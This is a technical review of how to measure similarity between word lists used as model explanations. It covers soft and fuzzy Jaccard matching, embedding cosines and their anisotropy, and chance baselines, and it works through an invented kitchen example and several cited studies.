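The difference between 0.43 and 0.67 comes entirely from whether "stove" and "oven" count as the same thing, which the encoder does not determine. Before computing any scores, a researcher can justify a threshold by asking people to label a sample of word pairs "same" or "different" and choosing the value that best separates the two groups. This threshold applies only to that encoder, because a cosine of 0.75 can indicate near-synonyms in one model and loosely associated words in another. Reporting the score at several thresholds is a simpler safeguard that lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

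### Fuzzy sets, word mover's distance and BERTScore

Fuzzy-set Jaccard drops the pairing step. In a fuzzy set, an item can belong to any degree between 0 and 1. A word's degree of membership in a list can be its highest similarity to any word in that list, so "oven" belongs to list B with degree 1 and to list A with degree 0.7. The score is the weighted Jaccard index with memberships in place of counts. The kitchen lists score 5.8/8, or 0.73. Several words can match the same word, so a list with five synonyms for "fridge" can get credit for all of them from a single "refrigerator" in the other list.

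Word mover's distance takes the size of the words into account. It treats each list as a quantity of material spread over its words in proportion to their counts, and moves the material of one list onto the words of the other. Each move is scored as the amount moved times the distance between the two words' embeddings, and the distance between the lists is the smallest possible total. A distance of 0 means the lists are identical. One word's material can go to several words, so the lists can have different lengths. The distance between embeddings is normally the straight-line distance, but 1 minus the similarity works for illustration. With that measure, the distance between the kitchen lists would be 0.22 if all the words had equal weight, which is exactly 1 minus the mean matched similarity. With the actual counts it is 0.19.

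BERTScore compares sentences, such as a machine translation (the candidate) and a reference translation. It embeds each token (a word or piece of a word) in context, so "sink" has one vector in a sentence about plumbing and another in a sentence about ships. It then matches each token to the most similar token in the other text, and several tokens can share one match. Precision is the average similarity over the candidate's tokens, recall is the average over the reference's tokens, and F1 combines them. With the similarities in the table above, the full kitchen lists get 0.78 for all three. With list A cut to three words, precision is 0.90 and recall is 0.62, because the missing words lower recall. BERTScore suits explanations written as sentences. In a bare word list, a word's only context is its neighbours, so reordering the list can change the score.

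### Three soft scores from 2026

Oikarinen and colleagues found that regenerating a concept list could change the concepts behind individual decisions. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much the lists themselves change. For each class in CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, they gave GPT-3.5 three prompts, twice each, and collected an average of 26 distinct concepts, of which 17 survived filtering. They ran the whole process five times. To compare the resulting vocabularies, they embedded the concepts with the sentence encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, paired them greedily, and counted pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.75. The mean soft Jaccard across the ten pairs of vocabularies was 0.48.

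If two vocabularies have equal length, a Jaccard score of 0.48 means that about 65% of the concepts in each have a partner in the other. Shi and colleagues describe this as moderate overlap and point to differences in wording and specificity. Within one vocabulary, they delete a concept as redundant only if its cosine similarity to one already kept is above 0.9. Two concepts with a similarity of about 0.8 could therefore count as different within a vocabulary but as the same across vocabularies, although the within-vocabulary similarity is calculated with a combination of two encoders.

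Soft matching also works across languages, where few words match exactly. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) put 68 questions about ethics, culture, health and society to five language models. They asked each question in English and requested one answer in English and one in Norwegian. From each answer they extracted up to 30 keywords, including two-word phrases, using tf-idf. Over 340 pairs of answers, the mean plain Jaccard index was 0.017. When they embedded the keywords with LaBSE, an encoder that places many languages in one space, and set the threshold at 0.70, the mean soft Jaccard index was 0.530.

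Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models expressed the same concepts in different words. The direction of the result is convincing, since plain overlap between English and Norwegian mostly reflects the difference in language. The size of the score is harder to interpret. Their method doesn't filter out stop words, so pairs such as "and" and "og" can count as shared concepts in any two answers. It also doesn't match keywords one to one. A keyword counts as shared if anything in the other list passes the threshold, and the formula uses the average of the two lists' counts. If "health", "healthy", "health care" and "public health" all passed the threshold with the single Norwegian keyword "helse", the average would be (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and the score would be 2.5/(5 − 2.5) = 1, whereas one-to-one matching would give 1/4.

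The highest score of the three comes from Gu, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Intent Discovery via MLLM-Guided Concept Generation and Semantic Propagation*. Their system groups clips of dialogue by the speaker's intent, such as complaining or apologising, without using labels. A language model that can process video then names each group with a short phrase. They ran the system with five random seeds on a dataset with 30 categories, embedded the phrases with the language model BERT, and used the Hungarian algorithm to pair them. With no threshold, the mean similarity of the matched pairs was 0.915.

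They interpret this as strong evidence that the phrases are reproducible, but several features of the design raise the score. The prompts force every phrase into the same form, two to six words beginning with a verb, as in "requesting help", so even phrases for different intents look alike to an encoder. The four comparisons that involve the last seed range from 0.887 to 0.893, and the other six from 0.920 to 0.940. The run with that seed was clearly different from the rest, but the cosine scale doesn't show whether a drop of about 0.04 is trivial or large. On a related dataset, Gu and colleagues also compared how different seeds grouped the clips, using normalised mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings. Even their most stable settings scored only 0.40. Phrases can therefore look stable even when the groups they describe have changed considerably.

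The three scores are not on the same scale. The last column of the table below shows the score that each study's pairing rule, threshold and formula would give the kitchen lists, using the invented similarities from the table above.

| Study | Lists compared | Encoder | Pairing and threshold | Published score | Kitchen lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | concept vocabularies from repeated prompts | all-mpnet-base-v2 | greedy, above 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
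| Nguyen and colleagues | keywords of English and Norwegian answers | LaBSE | any match, 0.70 or above | 0.530 | 0.67 |
| Gu and colleagues | phrases for groups found with different seeds | BERT | Hungarian, no threshold | 0.915 | 0.78 |

Even with the same encoder, the same two lists can score 0.43, 0.67 or 0.78, depending on how the score is calculated. Readers also can't convert one published score into another. For two sets of 30 phrases, a mean matched similarity of 0.915 is compatible with a soft Jaccard anywhere from 0.50 to 1 at a threshold of 0.75, because the mean doesn't show how many pairs fall below the threshold.

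List length also matters. Shi and colleagues' vocabulary for their main CIFAR-100 experiments has 892 concepts, so each concept has hundreds of possible matches, whereas a keyword in the language study has at most 30. The studies also change different things between their lists. One repeats a prompt, another switches language, and the third changes a random seed. So it would be wrong to conclude from 0.915 and 0.48 that names for intents are almost twice as reproducible as concepts for images.

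### Synonym weighting and fragile explanations

Soft matching has also changed estimates of how easily LIME's explanations can be disrupted by the rewording attacks that Burger, Walter and Le studied. *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) modified four measures to give partial credit for synonyms. These measures don't have to search for matching pairs, because the attack program records which word replaced which.

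The credit for a replaced pair, syn(a, b), runs from 0 to 1. In the main experiment, it is the cosine similarity of the two words in GloVe, a model that gives each word one fixed vector. Each measure uses this credit differently.

- The synonym-weighted Jaccard index adds the credits to the number of shared words and divides by the number of distinct words. If we treat the three soft pairs in the kitchen lists as replacements, this gives 3.9/8, or 0.49. Burger also describes a version that counts each replaced pair once in the denominator, which gives 3.9/5, or 0.78.
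- For Kendall's tau, Burger again counts mismatched positions, but a replaced pair at the same position now counts as 1 − syn(a, b) instead of 1. The kitchen lists rise from 0.40 to 0.54, all because of "stove" and "oven". "Refrigerator" and "fridge" get no credit because they are one place apart.
- The footrule divides the distance that a replaced word moves by syn(a, b), up to a maximum of one less than the list's length. The kitchen lists rise from 0.40 to 0.64.
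- RBO adds the credits to the overlap at each depth. If a pair counts from the depth at which both of its words have appeared, the extrapolated RBO of the kitchen lists at p = 0.9 rises from 0.50 to 0.81.

The footrule distance is zero when a replacement word takes the same rank as the original, however different the two words are, so replacing "oven" with "airport" in second place would add nothing to the distance.

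The experiment used tweets averaging 11 words and symptom descriptions averaging 29 words. For each combination of dataset, measure and threshold, Burger generated 50 attacks and then recalculated the final similarities with synonym weighting. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded at a threshold of 50%, before and after weighting.

| Measure | Tweets | Symptom descriptions |
|---|---|---|
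| Jaccard | 88% → 0% | 98% → 8% |
| Footrule | 83% → 2% | 92% → 0% |
| Kendall's tau, as defined above | 100% → 86% | 100% → 96% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 40% → 40% | 24% → 24% |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 28% → 14% | 20% → 12% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 7% → 0% | 8% → 0% |

*Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports the same success rates, so the two papers amount to one experiment. Both conclude that earlier work using the plain Jaccard index or the footrule may have greatly exaggerated LIME's fragility.

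Part of the drop follows from the design, because synonym weighting generally raises scores and so makes it harder for an attack to get below a fixed threshold of 50%. The successful Jaccard attacks on tweets had an average similarity of 0.46, just under the threshold, and weighting raised it to 0.61. Even undeserved credit would have turned many of these successes into failures. The attacks also targeted the unweighted score. Burger applied the weighting afterwards, because repeating the attacks would have taken more than a month of computing, and argues that this understates the benefit of weighting. But attacks that targeted the weighted score could use replacements that earn less credit, and might succeed more often than those in the table.

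Burger repeated the calculation with WordNet, which helps to separate deserved from undeserved credit because it gives full credit to listed synonyms and none to other words. Averaged over four thresholds from 30% to 60%, the success rate of Jaccard attacks on tweets was 54% without weighting, 34% with WordNet and 1% with GloVe. For symptom descriptions, the rates were 64%, 28% and 8%. Burger concludes that the source of the similarities matters little, which is roughly true for RBO but not for Jaccard. Synonyms explain part of the apparent fragility, but much of the rest disappears only if one accepts GloVe's partial credit for pairs that WordNet does not list.

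Synonym weighting changes RBO least at p = 0.5, where the top few words determine most of the score. In one attack, "indigestion" replaced "heartburn", the most important word in LIME's explanation, but ranked only fifth. Synonym weighting raised the Jaccard index from 0.50 to 0.62 and the footrule similarity from 0.39 to 0.61, but raised RBO at p = 0.5 only from 0.16 to 0.17. The low RBO is reasonable here because the same symptom had lost most of its importance in the explanation.

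Giving credit for synonyms also assumes that the replacement means the same thing in its sentence. Burger and colleagues give an example of an attack that changed "having headaches" to "assuming headaches" and "pain relievers" to "agony relievers". GloVe gives each word one vector regardless of context, so "having" and "assuming" get the same similarity score here as in a sentence where either word would fit. If LIME's explanation changes after such an edit, this may be because the document no longer makes sense, and no measure of similarity between the two word lists can detect that.

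## Comparing whole lists as single vectors

A quicker alternative to soft matching is to turn each list into one vector and calculate the cosine similarity between the two. Researchers either average the word embeddings or join the words into a text and pass it to a sentence encoder. Both methods count synonyms as similar without pairing words, but the score doesn't show which words made the lists similar, and it depends heavily on the encoder.

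### Averaging the word vectors

For a list A of n words, where e(w) is the embedding of word w, the average is

v(A) = (e(w₁) + e(w₂) + ... + e(wₙ)) / n

A researcher can account for word sizes in a word cloud by multiplying each embedding by the word's share of the total count instead of by 1/n. *Large-Scale Validation of Hypothesis Generation Systems via Candidate Ranking* (2018) does this for the word lists of a topic model, using each word's probability within the topic as its weight.

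If all word vectors have length 1, we can compute the cosine of two lists' averages from the similarities between words. The numerator is the sum of the similarities between every word in list A and every word in list B. For the denominator, we compute the same sum between list A and itself and between list B and itself, multiply the two sums, and take the square root. For the kitchen lists, the 25 cells of the invented similarity table add up to 7.9. Suppose any two different words within one list have a similarity of 0.2. Each list's own sum is then 5 + 20 × 0.2 = 9, and the cosine is 7.9/9, or 0.88. Weighting the words by their counts raises it to 0.93.

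The five pairs that soft matching found contribute only 3.9 of the 7.9. The other 4.0 comes from 20 cells, such as "sink" with "fridge", that no pairing rule would choose. *Don't Settle for Average, Go for the Max* (Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues, 2019) points out that the cosine of averaged embeddings is equivalent to a "soft cosine" that compares every word with every other word.

These extra cells give unrelated lists a high score. If all 25 similarities were 0.2, the cosine would still be 5/9, or 0.56. With twenty words in each list, it would be 80/96, or 0.83. Averaging cancels much of what is particular to each word and keeps what all the words have in common, and this effect grows with list length.

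The score also doesn't show how many words are wrong. If "airport" replaces "oven" and "volcano" replaces "fridge" in list B, and each new word has a similarity of 0.2 to everything in list A, the cosine falls only from 0.88 to 0.74, while the soft Jaccard falls from 0.64 to 0.37. Five near misses, with a similarity of 0.54 for each pair, would also give a cosine of 0.74.

An average ignores word order as well. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016) notes that shuffling the words of a sentence leaves the averaged vector unchanged. In a ranked word list, the top word therefore counts no more than the last, unless the researcher adds weights. Some weighting schemes work against the ranking. *When Do Discourse Markers Affect Computational Sentence Understanding?* (2023) describes one that gives a word less weight the more often it occurs in the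 training texts, so a common word such as "car" would count for little even if it were the largest in the cloud.

Averages are therefore better for checking whether two lists concern the same topic than whether they name the same things. *Bridging the Gap* (2016), which matches search queries to medical articles, similarly treats averages as adequate for classification and clustering, which depend on a document's overall topic, but compares individual words when the query is short. Zhelezniak and colleagues build a single vector from the largest value in each position instead of the average, and compare these vectors with a fuzzy Jaccard index. On sentence similarity benchmarks, this beat comparing averaged vectors by cosine similarity when the word vectors were trained without human labels.

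### Joining the words into a text

In the second method, the researcher gives an encoder the whole list as a string, such as "kitchen, stove, sink, counter, refrigerator". The encoder embeds each token in context, as BERTScore does, and then produces one vector for the string, either by averaging the token vectors or by taking the vector of a special marker at the start. Word sizes are lost unless the researcher repeats the larger words. Order and punctuation can now affect the result.

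Most sentence encoders learned from text that is unlike a bare list. The model all-mpnet-base-v2, for example, learned from large collections of sentence pairs, in which verbs and function words connect the nouns. Two bare lists share an unusual format, which could bring their vectors closer whatever words they contain. A list and a caption with the same content words could end up further apart than they should because their formats differ.

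The available evidence on the size of this effect is indirect. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, put different instructions in front of the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts and measured how evenly the resulting vectors filled the space, on a scale from 0 to 1. The encoder gte-Qwen2 scored 0.005 with instructions for classification and 0.078 with instructions for judging similarity. The words around a text can therefore considerably change how the vectors are spread, at least in encoders built to follow instructions.

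Other results suggest that the missing grammar may matter less. *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders* (2023) swapped words within sentences and found that five encoders had difficulty detecting the change. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 19 encoders on several datasets, including PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning because of word order. For the ten encoders with the most evenly spread vectors, cosine similarity had an average rank correlation of 0.24 with the PAWS labels and 0.86 with human ratings on a standard sentence-similarity benchmark. If an encoder responds mainly to which words are present, a list and a sentence with the same content words should get similar vectors.

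None of these experiments used word lists, so researchers who compare word lists should test the effect of format directly. They can encode each list with commas, with spaces, and inside a short sentence, shuffle the words a few times, and report the range of cosine similarities.

### How training changes what is close

BERT was trained to predict hidden tokens, about 15% of those in a text, from the remaining ones. This task doesn't require the cosine between two texts' averaged vectors to track their similarity in meaning. Words that fit the same contexts tend to have similar vectors.

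Sentence encoders such as all-mpnet-base-v2 start from a model like BERT and add contrastive training, which raises the cosine similarity of texts that belong together, such as two paraphrases, relative to that of mismatched pairs. Which texts end up close together therefore depends on the training pairs. An encoder trained on paraphrases brings together texts with the same meaning, while one trained on questions and answers also brings together texts that only share a topic.

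CLIP is also trained contrastively, but on pairs of images and captions, so two texts are close if they fit similar pictures. The training directly adjusts cosines between images and texts. Comparing word lists uses the cosine between two texts, which the training affects only indirectly.

In *On the Difference of BERT-style and CLIP-style Text Encoders*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared the encoders' similarity scores for pairs of image captions with human similarity ratings, and with a label for whether both captions described the same image. The correlation with the human ratings was 70.2 (out of 100) for the largest BERT-style model and 68.7 for a large CLIP text encoder. The correlation with the same-image label was 43.5 for the BERT-style model and 45.0 for CLIP. The difference was much larger in a test of whether sentences were grammatical, where the same two models scored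 65.5 and 30.6, but grammar hardly matters for a word list.

Comparing explanations of image models by CLIP similarity is appealing because the words are supposed to describe something visible, but the comparison can be circular. *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models* (2022) found that CLIP's text distances tracked changes in generated images better than a sentence encoder's did, and suggests that this is because the image generator itself used CLIP. Similarly, CLIP-Dissect and SpLiCE both choose words with CLIP, so a CLIP cosine between their words and a reference list can be inflated by associations that CLIP itself introduced. A text-only encoder provides a more independent check.

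### Unrelated texts with high scores

An embedding space is isotropic if its vectors point evenly in all directions, and anisotropic if they favour some directions. In an isotropic space, the average cosine between two random texts would be about 0. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that the vectors in almost every layer of three language models occupied a narrow cone. In GPT-2, the average cosine between two random words was roughly 0.6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last.

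Parupudi's measurements show how much encoders still differ. The table gives the average cosine between random pairs of sentences for six of them.

| Encoder | Main training task | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | predicting the next word | 0.996 |
| BERT-base | filling in hidden words | 0.549 |
| all-mpnet-base | contrastive | 0.016 |
| BGE-base | contrastive | 0.316 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | contrastive | 0.415 |
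| E5-large | contrastive | 0.696 |

A cosine of 0.6 would be a strong match in all-mpnet-base but below the average for unrelated sentences in E5-large. Gu and colleagues embedded their intent phrases with BERT, and the 0.915 they reported is less impressive given that plain BERT averages 0.549 for random sentences. The two figures are not directly comparable, because short phrases of the same form probably have a higher average than random sentences. Parupudi did not test CLIP's text encoder, and its average can't be inferred from the others.

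Contrastive training rewards differences between cosines, not their absolute level, so it does not guarantee an average near 0. It divides each cosine by a constant called the temperature and takes the exponential to get a weight, then compares the matching text's weight with those of the mismatched texts. E5's temperature is 0.01, so a lead of only 0.05 in cosine gives the matching text e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of a mismatched one. The encoder can therefore separate good pairs from bad ones while all its scores stay in a narrow, high band.

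The same cosine can therefore correspond to very different degrees of similarity. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six sentence encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average rating between 0.70 and 0.76 for three encoders, including all-mpnet-base-v2, but only about 0.2 for e5-base and gte-base. The share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 was 17.5% with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 84.5% with gte-base, while people rated 24.5% of all the pairs 0.8 or higher.

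All six encoders still ranked the pairs in a similar order to people, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. The highest correlation came from e5-base, even though its values were among the most misleading. The encoder with values closest to the ratings, all-mpnet-base-v2, had the lowest correlation. An encoder with plausible-looking scores is therefore not necessarily the best at telling which of two pairs is more similar.

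Unrelated texts can score high because all embeddings share an offset or because one dimension dominates the variance, and the two causes need different corrections. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) notes that adding the same vector to every embedding changes the average cosine but not the isotropy, if isotropy is defined as how evenly the embeddings vary around their mean. In E5-large, the cause is mostly a shared offset. Its random pairs score 0.696, but no dimension holds more than 0.2% of the variance. In GPT-2, one dimension holds 41% of the variance and dominates every comparison. A shared offset mainly raises the scores, while a dominant dimension also makes their ranking less accurate. Parupudi found that the average rank correlation between cosine and the correct labels was 0.32 on the nine encoders with the most concentrated variance, compared with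 0.60 on the other ten.

### Common words, related words and opposites

BERT's cosines also vary with how common a word is. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, used pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had labelled whether the word had the same meaning in both sentences, and a cosine threshold of 0.8 best reproduced their labels. Among the most frequent tenth of the words, experts judged the meaning to be the same in 54% of pairs, but only 25% of pairs passed the threshold.

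The effect also appeared between different words and persisted after the researchers controlled for human similarity ratings. They suggest it arises because BERT's vectors for a common word are spread over a larger region. Adding word frequency to a model that predicted human ratings from cosine hardly improved its predictions, so there is no simple correction. For word lists, this implies that BERT may understate matches between everyday words such as "car" and "table" relative to matches between rare words. The study did not test contrastively trained encoders.

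Another difficulty is that cosine measures relatedness, which is broader than sameness of meaning. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, rotated GloVe's word vectors so that many of the axes matched recognisable subjects. The cosine of two words is then the sum of contributions from each axis. Two words can have a positive cosine because they share a subject, even if neither could replace the other in an explanation. For example, "ultraviolet" and "light" had a cosine of 0.485, of which 0.296 came from an axis about the spectrum, and "ultraviolet" and "spacecraft" had a cosine of 0.260, mostly from an axis about space.

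Some uses call for such credit. Zhelezniak and colleagues want "he has a cat" and "she had one dog" to be similar, because both describe owning a pet. But if a neuron responds to cats and not dogs, the same credit would hide the important mistake of naming dogs instead of cats.

Opposites can score high for the same reason. "Symmetric" and "asymmetric" describe the same property and fit into almost the same sentences, so training on word use tends to place their vectors close together. In Agarwal and colleagues' analysis of breast masses, "asymmetric" pointed to a malignant mass and "symmetric" to a benign one. A second explainer that reversed the two words would have been wrong about the classifier, but the pooled cosine between the two explanations for malignant masses could still have been high.

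### When training leaves the cosine undetermined

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raise a more basic objection. They study the kind of linear model that recommender systems use, which gives each user and each item (such as a film) a vector. The model predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors, which is the numerator of the cosine formula. Training includes regularisation, a penalty on large numbers that keeps the model from fitting noise.

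They compare two common penalties. Write the table of users and items as X, and let A and B be the matrices that the model learns, so that the rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. Training minimises one of these:

1. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first formula depends only on the product ABᵀ, so multiplying any column of B by a constant and dividing the same column of A by it changes the cosines between items but not the predictions or the penalty.

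Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first entry of both gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Tripling the second entry instead gives a cosine of −0.8. If we also divide the matching entry in every user vector by three, all three versions make the same recommendations, so the training data give no reason to prefer one. Steck and colleagues show that, in a model with as many dimensions as items, one choice of scaling constants makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0.

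The second formula penalises the two sets of vectors separately, which removes this freedom and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

The proof covers only these linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, but they do not derive or test any. Models such as GloVe are closer to those in the proof, because they implicitly factorise a table of which words occur together, though they do not minimise the first formula. Sentence encoders trained on cosine itself are further away, since stretching one dimension would change the cosines and therefore the training loss. Steck and colleagues even propose training on cosine as one remedy. The result is a good reason to ask what a given encoder's training optimised, but it is not evidence that cosines from all-mpnet-base-v2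 are arbitrary.

### Making the scores usable

The easiest improvement is to choose an encoder trained for comparing texts. Parupudi found that the best alternative measure beat cosine by an average of only 0.001 in rank correlation on the ten encoders with evenly spread vectors, nearly all of them contrastively trained, and by 0.055 on the other nine. Switching from cosine to another formula is therefore worthwhile mainly for plain language models such as BERT and GPT-2, which a better encoder could usually replace.

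Centring subtracts the average vector of a large sample of texts from every embedding, which removes a shared offset. In the kitchen example, the similarity of 0.2 between unrelated words acts as this offset. Removing it lowers the cosine of the averaged lists from 0.88 to 0.73, or from 0.74 to 0.43 in the version with "airport" and "volcano". Completely unrelated lists now score 0 at any length. Real offsets are less uniform, and the result depends on which texts the researcher averages.

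Whitening also rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions. A related method deletes the few directions with the most variance. When Parupudi deleted ten of these, the rank correlation of cosine with the correct labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42 on the nine uneven encoders. Deleting ten random directions instead changed the gap between cosine and the other measures only slightly. On the evenly spread encoders, deleting the ten highest-variance directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, because they carried useful information. Neither centring nor whitening solves the problem of relatedness. "Ultraviolet" and "light" scored 0.485 in Yamagiwa and colleagues' vectors, which were already centred and whitened.

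Tacheny leaves the vectors unchanged and converts the scores, using an increasing function fitted to 5,749 sentence pairs with human ratings. Before conversion, people had also rated at least 0.8 for only 29% to 73% of the pairs that passed a threshold of 0.8, depending on the encoder. After conversion, the share was 79% to 86% for all six encoders. But the converted scores did not match human ratings on two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions, so using this method on word lists would require human ratings of word lists.

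Without such ratings, the safest use of a pooled cosine is to rank lists within one encoder, for example by which of two explainers' lists is closer to the same reference list. The lists should have the same length and format, since differences in either can change the score regardless of the explanation. Even then, the ranking can depend on the encoder. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) scored pairs of news articles with two encoders and found that the scores were strongly correlated, although one encoder tended to give higher values. Tacheny found that two encoders ranked two sentence pairs in opposite orders of similarity in 8% to 15% of cases. A small lead for one explainer may therefore disappear with a different encoder, so the ranking is worth repeating with a second one.

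## Finding the baseline score

The kitchen lists have a plain Jaccard index of 0.25, a soft Jaccard of 0.64 and an averaged-vector cosine of 0.88. To interpret these scores, we need to know what unrelated lists would score (the baseline score, or floor) and what two good lists for the same thing would score (the ceiling). A cosine of 0.88 would mean very little if unrelated lists averaged 0.85, while a Jaccard index of 0.25 would be impressive if good lists rarely got above 0.30. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), which studies how one explainer's output varies between runs, makes the same point about stability, that whether the variation shows up depends on the measure and the baseline.

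### Overlap between random lists

For exact matching, we can calculate a simple baseline. Suppose two sources each draw k different words at random from a vocabulary of N words. Each word in the first list has a k/N chance of being in the second, and there are k such words, so the lists share k²/N words on average. The probability that they share exactly x words is

P(x) = C(k, x) × C(N − k, k − x) / C(N, k)

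where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. This is the hypergeometric distribution. For k = 5 and N = 50, the average is 25/50, or half a word. The lists share no words with probability 0.58 and one word with probability 0.35, which leaves 0.07 for two or more. The kitchen lists share two.

| Vocabulary size N | Average shared words | Probability of two or more | Consistency index of the kitchen lists |
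|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.39 |
| 15,000 | 0.002 | below 0.000001 | 0.40 |

The last column corrects the overlap for chance using Kuncheva's consistency index, which *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) applies to sets of selected genes. For r shared words, the index is (rN − k²) / (k(N − k)). It is 1 for identical lists, 0 for lists that overlap as much as expected by chance, and negative for lists that overlap less.

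*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses the same distribution to test whether two sets of ten attention heads (components of a language model) overlap more than expected by chance. The expected Jaccard index falls as the number of available heads grows, so even moderate values are highly significant.

Longer lists overlap more by chance. Two random lists of 30 words from a vocabulary of 500 share 1.8 words on average. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) compared several explainers of text classifiers with a baseline that picked words almost at random. Under one rule for choosing how many words to keep, two explainers kept about seven on average. These longer lists raised their baseline, and their agreement with the other methods did not exceed it.

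Soft matching also raises the chance level, because each word has several possible partners. If ten words, including the word itself, pass the threshold for each word, the expected number of matching pairs is about ten times k²/N. Real vocabularies are less regular, so the baseline has to come from enumeration or simulation. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) enumerated all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features and compared measures that give credit for similar features. The only one of these without a chance correction behaved very differently from the rest.

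### Why random words are too easy to beat

With a vocabulary of 15,000 words, almost any two lists written in English would beat the random baseline. Captions of very different scenes share words such as "room", "white" and "table", and neither captioners nor explainers choose words with equal probability. The expected overlap is therefore the sum, over every word in the vocabulary, of the probability that the word appears in a list from the first source times the probability that it appears in an unrelated list from the second. If ten common words each appear in 20% of the lists from each source, those words alone add 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4 expected shared words, compared with 0.002 for the uniform draw.

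*LaVCa* (Matsuyama, Nishimoto and Takagi, 2025) used language models to write a caption for each voxel (a small volume of brain tissue measured by a scanner) in people's visual cortex. "Person" and "people" were frequent in the captions for both a region known to respond to bodies and one known to respond to faces, so captions from the two regions can share words even if they describe different functions.

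A better random control preserves how often each concept occurs. Shi and colleagues built one to test whether their classifier's named concepts carried the right meaning. They first strengthened the concepts that an object detector had found in each image, which raised accuracy on ImageNet from 81.74% to 87.06%. When they shuffled which concepts were strengthened, keeping the number per image and each concept's overall frequency the same, accuracy was 81.08%. On a collection of bird photographs, the correct concepts raised accuracy from 76.46% to 83.16%, and the shuffled ones lowered it to 53.54%. Uniformly random concepts would have been a weaker control because they would also have changed how often each concept was strengthened.

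### Mismatched pairs

For word lists, the easiest way to keep frequencies and lengths intact is to compare real lists for different categories. If two sources each describe the same 20 categories, there are 20 matched pairs, such as kitchen with kitchen, and 380 mismatched pairs, such as the first source's kitchen list with the second source's bus list. The baseline is the average score of the mismatched pairs. The same method works for every measure, including pooled cosines, where unrelated texts score above zero because of how the encoder arranges its vectors.

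The mismatched lists should come from the same two sources as the matched ones. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) measured how well language models restore meaningful variable names to programs reconstructed from machine code, using the cosine between the restored and original names. Its first baseline compared original names with other original names, which made the baseline 0.074 too high and made real success look like chance. A baseline built from each model's own output put the restored names 0.072 to 0.137 above chance. Likewise, a study that compares an explainer with a captioner should build its baseline from mismatched pairs of explainer and captioner outputs, not from pairs of unrelated captions.

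Another option is to run the explainer itself on meaningless input. *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026), which reconstructs text from brain activity, kept its whole search procedure but replaced each candidate text's score with a random number, generating 200 random texts for each real one. This baseline includes whatever the language model would have written regardless of the brain activity. Feeding random feature vectors to an explainer that writes sentences would give the same kind of baseline.

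### Shuffles within a category

Scoring above the bus list is still easy, because both kitchen lists contain "kitchen". If the explainer describes individual images, a stricter control pairs its words for one kitchen photograph with the captioner's words for another. Subtracting this shuffled score from the matched score leaves the part of the similarity that is specific to the image.

Matsuyama and colleagues ran both kinds of shuffle. To score a voxel's caption, they computed its cosine similarity to the caption of each image the participant had seen, then the rank correlation between those similarities and the voxel's measured responses. The correlation averaged 0.264 across the 5,000 best-predicted voxels in each of four participants. It fell to about 0.04 when they shuffled captions across all of these voxels. They also shuffled captions within eight regions with a known preference.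 The table shows one region for each type of preference.

| Region | Known preference | Original captions | Shuffled within region | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBA | bodies | 0.157 | 0.018 | 0.139 |
| OFA | faces | 0.095 | 0.028 | 0.067 |
| PPA | places | 0.213 | 0.151 | 0.062 |
| VWFA-1 | words | 0.158 | 0.034 | 0.124 |

The place region PPA has the highest original score of all eight regions, but 71% of that score remains when captions are shuffled within the region. Any caption from PPA predicts its voxels fairly well, probably because most of the captions mention places. The face region OFA has less than half of PPA's original score, but a slightly larger share of it depends on giving each voxel its own caption. Neither the original scores alone nor the whole-cortex shuffle alone would show this.

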